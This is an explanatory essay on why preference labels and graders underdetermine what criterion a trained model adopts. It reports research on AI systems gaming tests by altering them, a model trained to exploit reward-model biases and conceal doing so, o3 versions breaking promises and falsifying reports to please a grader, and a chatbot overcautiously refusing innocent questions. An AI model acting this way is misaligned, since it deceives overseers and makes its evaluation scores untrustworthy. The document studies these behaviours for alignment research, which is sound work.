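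The two reward models had the same training data, which left the contrast between "love" and "freedom" unexplained. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Gemma and Llama across 54 versions of the question. The Llama models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was one of degree, since even for Llama, the ten highest-scoring replies included more words about relationships than about achievement.

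The same difference was already present in the original language models' word probabilities, before any preference training. To see whether preference data would remove it, the researchers trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data.

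Part of the criterion the model adopted therefore came from neither the annotators nor their instructions. Methods that look for patterns in preference pairs could not have found that part, because the pairs were identical.

### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true criterion, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving a language model a criterion they had chosen. They trained it on invented documents about odd biases in reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

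The three teams that found the objective had the model's training data and its weights, which let them study its internal numbers. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The training data were unusually helpful because they included the documents used to plant the objective. When a model picks up an unintended criterion from ordinary labels, there may be no document that describes it.

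Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The documents described 52 tastes, and the researchers left five of them out of the later training. The model catered to those five as well, so its criterion was evidently more general than a list of habits and closer to "do what reward models like".

Questioning the model did not reveal the criterion. In the original study, the model sometimes revealed it when prompted to write the user's side of the conversation (1.2% of attempts) or to continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour (11.4%). In the replication, both methods almost never worked.

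A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features was active when the model inserted a country's population, recommended a film or urged people to vote, and when it processed the planted documents. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they had planted. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual description would not have led an auditor to the objective. The researchers are unsure whether the feature would have helped in a real investigation.

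### Why "whatever the grader wants" fits every label

Developers now train many models with a grader, an automatic process that scores answers in place of an annotator. For programming tasks, the grader may simply run some tests. Suppose the developers want working programs, and the model produces these three:

| Program | What the developers want? | Grader's label |
|---|---|---|
| Works and passes the tests | Yes | Good |
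| Doesn't work and fails the tests | No | Bad |
| Doesn't work, but alters the tests so that it passes | No | Good |

The criterion "write working programs" fits only the first two labels. The criterion "do whatever the grader rewards" fits all three and would fit any others, because the labels are the grader's verdicts, including its mistakes. This second criterion therefore has a reconstruction accuracy of 100% by definition. Correcting the third label would not rule it out, because what the grader rewards would change too.

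Studying the labels can show what the grader rewards, but not whether the model has adopted those standards or instead aims to satisfy the grader. Either way, the model behaves the same as long as it predicts the grader correctly. The two possibilities lead to different behaviour only if the model's belief about the grader changes while the user's or developer's wishes do not.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

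Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They had four versions saved at different points of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. When asked for a random odd number, one late version noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4.

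An anecdote like that isn't a measurement. Putting claims about graders into the prompt is also unreliable, because a model may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested. The researchers instead trained the model to believe such claims, using thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These described what the grader and others prefer, but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

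They began with matters of style that have no right answer, such as whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model read that the grader prefers single marks and users prefer double. Another copy read the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of single marks when the grader prefers single and users prefer double − rate of single marks when the grader prefers double and users prefer single

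If the rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe the grader's taste as conflicting with users' taste, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader than earlier ones did, whether the conflict was with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict was between two of those three, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

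A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
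|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because the training had not been fully effective. The method also detected a change in two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

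The evidence that reinforcement learning increases this tendency comes from a single training run, and the versions tested were not the public release of o3. The invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that would not easily explain why the late version reacted so much more strongly than the early one. The researchers had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to convince it.

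### Are behavioural tests enough?

One reader of the 2024 post on sparse autoencoders asked whether the method was necessary. Someone could instead look through scored answers, notice that the high-scoring ones often contain "thank you", add "thank you" to an answer and see the score rise. The reader said that AI companies already work this way and had found strong biases, such as the preference for length.

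The post's author replied that features help researchers come up with ideas and isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also remove a full stop, and the model might be reacting to that. The point is fair, but nobody compared the two approaches, and several of the more recent methods rely on edited or specially chosen answers without looking inside the model.

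Another, more general argument for testing is that users are affected by what a model does, so if it behaves well in every case that matters, its criterion has no practical importance. Hoffman similarly accepted equations that predicted a clinician's ratings, whether or not they described the clinician's thinking.

The usual reply is that tests cover only the situations somebody foresaw. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it approved the April 2025 update, and few people would think to check whether a reward model gives lower scores to answers that contain web addresses. A larger and more varied set of tests reduces this problem but can't cover every situation a chatbot will meet.

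More tests help less if a model has learned to satisfy graders, because each test also has a grader. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty, so a developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model was fairly honest. Højmark and colleagues point out in their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that a good score then no longer distinguishes a well-aligned model from one that will behave badly when nobody is grading. Training against the bad behaviour may not help either, since the model may only learn more about what the grader rewards.

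Still, the researchers exposed this with a behavioural test. They counted broken promises and didn't need to read the model's internal numbers. They did need a specific rival explanation for the model's good behaviour, so that they could create a situation in which the two explanations predicted different results.

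## Why the same labels fit more than one criterion

Good behaviour in tests can have more than one explanation, and so can a set of labels. Suppose a company marks replies from its customer service staff as good or bad, and a model learns from these four:

| Reply | Polite? | Formal? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We would be grateful if you could resend the form." | Yes | Yes | Good |
| "Thank you for your patience. Your refund is on its way." | Yes | Yes | Good |
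| "ugh, read the instructions" | No | No | Bad |
| "lol not our problem" | No | No | Bad |

"Polite replies are good" predicts all four labels, and so does "formal replies are good". The two criteria disagree about new replies:

| New reply | If "polite" is the criterion | If "formal" is the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "hey, thanks so much for spotting this!" | Good | Bad |
| "Your complaint is without merit and has wasted this department's time." | Bad | Good |

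The labels also fit a rule that a good reply must be both polite and formal, and a rule that either is enough. The casual thank-you is good under two of the four rules and bad under the other two, so the labels alone give no reason to expect one answer over the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general form. If annotators have labelled m of n possible examples, and there are k possible labels, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit. For any unlabelled example, each possible label follows from an equal share of those rules.

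If every labeled reply is either both polite and formal or neither, the labels fit four rules, which require politeness, formality, both, or at least one of the two. More replies of these two kinds, however many, would not narrow down the rules, but a label for one casual but polite reply would eliminate two of them.

Models still generalise because training favours some rules over others, a preference the annotators don't control. Training may favour simpler rules, or rules close to what a language model learned before training on any labels.

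### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of the image model ResNet-50 that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

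The team also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. The copies' accuracy varied more on scans from a camera type missing from the training data. Two of the copies gave predicted probabilities that were about equally trustworthy on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in trustworthiness on the new one.

Those labels recorded facts, so the problem doesn't depend on annotators having different standards. It also affects reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data, especially if their underlying language models had been pretrained from different random seeds. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, starting from the same language model. Their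 scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. In the usual formula for converting scores to preferences, a 2-point lead means an 88% chance of being preferred. The gaps between two answers' scores also varied substantially, so different zero points don't fully explain the disagreement.

Underspecification differs from the problem with toxicity filters that react to the word "gay". That shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, so every copy will tend to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues' example of such a shortcut is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. With polite and formal replies, neither criterion scores better, so chance differences in training can determine which one a model learns. Retraining with new random numbers may expose such differences, but it won't expose a shortcut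 that improves accuracy on the training data.

### One score for annotators who disagree

In the cases so far, a single criterion could have produced all the labels. When annotators have conflicting criteria, training has to combine them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The result covers all "hidden context", their term for whatever affects the labels but isn't given to the model, such as who the annotator was.

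Suppose 55% of annotators rank answer A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. Adding up each answer's win rates against the other two gives:

- A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- B: 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45
- C: 0.45 + 0.00 = 0.45

B comes first, although most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. The full ranking is B, A, C, which no annotator holds.

The reason lies in how training fits the scores. It adjusts them until no small change would improve the fit, and at that point each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. For A, with s for the scores and σ for the function that turns a lead into a probability,

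σ(s_A − s_B) + σ(s_A − s_C) = 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

A higher score means a higher predicted total, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by total. Solving the equations for all three answers gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B above A, although the majority prefers A. Its ranking matches 67% of the labels, whereas the majority's ranking (A, B, C) would match 70%. The model that fits the probabilities most closely therefore does not always reproduce the most labels.

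The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. The second condition matters because including C reverses the order of A and B, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B. Without C, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that a reward model's score for an answer depends on which other answers people compared it with. Whoever chooses the answers to show annotators therefore influences the criterion too.

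B may be a reasonable choice, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. The problem is that developers who train a reward model adopt this voting rule, usually without deliberately choosing it.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but does much greater harm to the few who need it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example. An evaluator always values one option at 1, and values another at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest.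 The evaluator prefers the first option 60% of the time, although the second is worth 4 on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also tested reward models trained on HH-RLHF, where annotators labelled half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Reward models preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of prompts when trained on the harmlessness labels, 52.4% when trained on the helpfulness labels, and 25.1% when trained on both.

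The researchers address this with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which should be wide where the labels conflict. When they compared answers by average score, one version rated the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of prompts. Using the low end of the range instead reduced this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Developers can use a wide range to detect a conflict, but not to identify its cause.

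### Other voting rules and richer labels

Developers can choose a different rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes one that always selects an answer that beats every other answer head to head, if there is one, so it would select A in the example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reweighting the standard training objective can also make it respect majorities. It also cites a result that ordinary training already follows the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison, which appears to conflict with the Borda finding. The resulting rule may therefore depend on how the labelling was organised.

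Following the majority is not always possible. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, every answer loses to another answer.

A developer would want to know what the disagreement consists of before choosing a rule, but anonymous pairwise labels may not show this. Suppose every comparison among A, B and C splits evenly. Half the annotators may rank A over B over C and the other half the reverse, or all of them may be indifferent and clicking at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that better statistical methods cannot distinguish such cases without richer data.

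Asking each person the same question twice would help, since people with firm views will mostly repeat their answers and people who click at random will change half. Longer rankings would also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers. In the example, annotators with the two opposite rankings would always put B in the middle, while random clickers would do so only a third of the time.

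### What people value and how they err

Even a complete record of a person's choices doesn't show whether they wanted what they chose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe behaviour as the result of a person's values, R, and a "planner", p, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour, p(R).

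Take an annotator who regularly prefers flattering answers to accurate ones. All these accounts predict the same labels:

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Correctly |
| Accuracy | Badly, because flattery is misleading |
| Nothing | By habit |
| The absence of flattery | By always picking the less valued answer |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any values fit any behaviour if the planner, the process assumed to turn values into choices, is free to vary. Watching the annotator for longer doesn't help identify the values, because the competing combinations of values and planner also imply the same future choices.

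Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program can turn the first account in the table into the last by reversing both the values and the planner, which takes only two minus signs. The two accounts are therefore almost equally simple, but a chatbot that acted on one would do the opposite of a chatbot that acted on the other. Another very simple account is that people always do exactly what they want and never make mistakes.

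The paper also argues that the sensible account, with realistic values and realistic mistakes, is more complex than these. That account would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is less convincing, because human behaviour is complicated and a complicated account could still be the shortest way to produce it. The argument from the two minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

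This ambiguity matters to a developer who wants a chatbot to serve the annotators' values without copying their mistakes, but not to one who only wants to predict labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", beliefs about values and mistakes that can't be learned from observing behaviour. These assumptions can be modest. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) suggests assuming only that people's choices match their preferences more often than not. With enough repeated choices between every pair of options, that is enough to recover the preferences, and it immediately rules out the annotator who always picks the less valued answer.

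But the assumption fails when people make the same mistake most of the time. If an annotator values accuracy but is misled by flattery on 60% of pairs, the method will infer that the annotator values flattery. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the assumed pattern of mistakes can badly distort the inferred values in the worst case. In the paper's experiments, though, the inferred values became steadily more accurate as the assumed pattern got closer to the truth. Modest assumptions can therefore be enough if they are roughly true of the annotators.

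Difficult decisions can help reveal values. In the pet code example, an annotator who minded wrongful flags more than misses had a threshold of 67% instead of 50%. If every dog is obviously large or small, both thresholds give the same labels, but they give different labels to a dog that annotators are 60% sure about. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that uncertain decisions make such trade-offs easier to identify, even when people decide imperfectly.

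Outcomes are another source of evidence. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can detect systematic mistakes by judges, doctors or managers. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied the method to New York City judges. It warned that when a judge seems to have misjudged whether a defendant will miss court, the decision may instead reflect the judge's preferences or information missing from the data.

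### Models that recognise the annotator

A model may also learn to recognise who produced an example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language datasets in which a few people had produced most of the examples, and trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators in each. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, its F1 scores for the five were between 0.76 and 0.91. BERT did much worse on the largest dataset, which had 380 annotators.

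They then tested BERT on examples written by people who had written none of its training data. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of the five groups of annotators tested was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The groups were small, so the individual figures are uncertain. In a related test with the most productive annotators, moving some of a person's questions into the training data raised accuracy on the rest of that person's questions by 10 to 20 points. This suggests that the lower accuracy was not simply due to harder questions.

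These annotators had written the questions, so the text contained their habits of phrasing. This doesn't happen when people only label other people's comments. Chatbot data may be more like the annotators' questions, because the person who writes the prompt often also picks the better answer. A reward model could then learn that people who write prompts in a certain style prefer lists. That would improve its score on held-out conversations by the same people but might not help with anyone else's.

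### Controlled edits

Researchers need evidence beyond an ordinary held-out test to narrow the choice between criteria. The most direct approach is to change one feature of an example and see whether the label changes. D'Amour and colleagues did this with copies of BERT trained to judge how similar two sentences are. They had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The copies matched people's ratings about equally well but differed substantially in how strongly they associated professions with one sex.

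If a company rewrites polite, formal replies in a casual but equally polite style and the model's scores don't change, formality doesn't affect the scores for those replies. It may still affect the scores for other replies. Broker A's preference for dividends reversed depending on profit margins, so testing an edit on only one kind of company would have been misleading.

Edits also tend to change more than intended. For example, morphing a face to look better groomed alters other aspects of it. Edits can test only features that a person or program has already proposed. Testing an edit on a model gives evidence about the criterion the model adopted. To learn about the annotators' criterion, researchers have to show them the edited examples.

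### Examples on which the candidates disagree

Researchers can also collect labels for examples to which rival criteria would give different labels. In the customer service case, one casual polite reply and one formal rude reply are enough to show which of the four rules the annotator follows, if the annotator labels both carefully. This is more efficient than collecting more ordinary replies, and it addresses the weakness Dawes exposed when he found that equations with random weights predicted about as well as models of the judges.

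Researchers can distinguish only between criteria they have listed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to extend the list by training several models on the same data while forcing them to rely on different features. Examples on which these models disagree are good candidates for new labels. But a dataset may lack the examples needed to reveal some criteria. If every answer is secular, for instance, the labels can't show whether a person prefers traditional or secular answers. And no example can distinguish a person who values flattery from one who values accuracy but always mistakes flattering answers for accurate ones, because both would always choose the same answer.

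### Unseen annotators

Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples from annotators who contributed nothing to the training data. If accuracy does not fall, the model has probably not relied on the habits of particular people. If it falls, the new annotators may have different standards, or their examples may be harder. Geva and colleagues also moved a few of these examples into training, which helps to show whether the model was unfamiliar with the new annotators or their examples were harder.

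New annotators can't reveal a mistake they share with the old ones, such as failing to recognise African American English. The test is more demanding if the new annotators come from a different population or are given information that the first group lacked.

### Agreement between independent methods

If two methods each wrongly report a feature one time in five, both will do so only one time in 25 if their errors are independent, but errors are often related. Inverse Constitutional AI and the feature-based method of Movva and colleagues both look for patterns in the same preference labels, so if long answers in a dataset also happen to be more accurate, both methods may report a preference for length. Reward models share errors too. *Helping or Herding?* found more agreement between models from the same pretraining run, and *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models tend to favour answers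 from the language model they were built on, whatever their training data.

Agreement between methods means more when they use different evidence, such as people's choices and their stated reasons. Disagreement can be just as useful. In the stockings study, the shoppers' choices pointed to position but their explanations did not, so the experimenters knew that something was wrong with the explanations. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), chatbots trained mainly for harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals high, but a second reward model not used in training scored them low.
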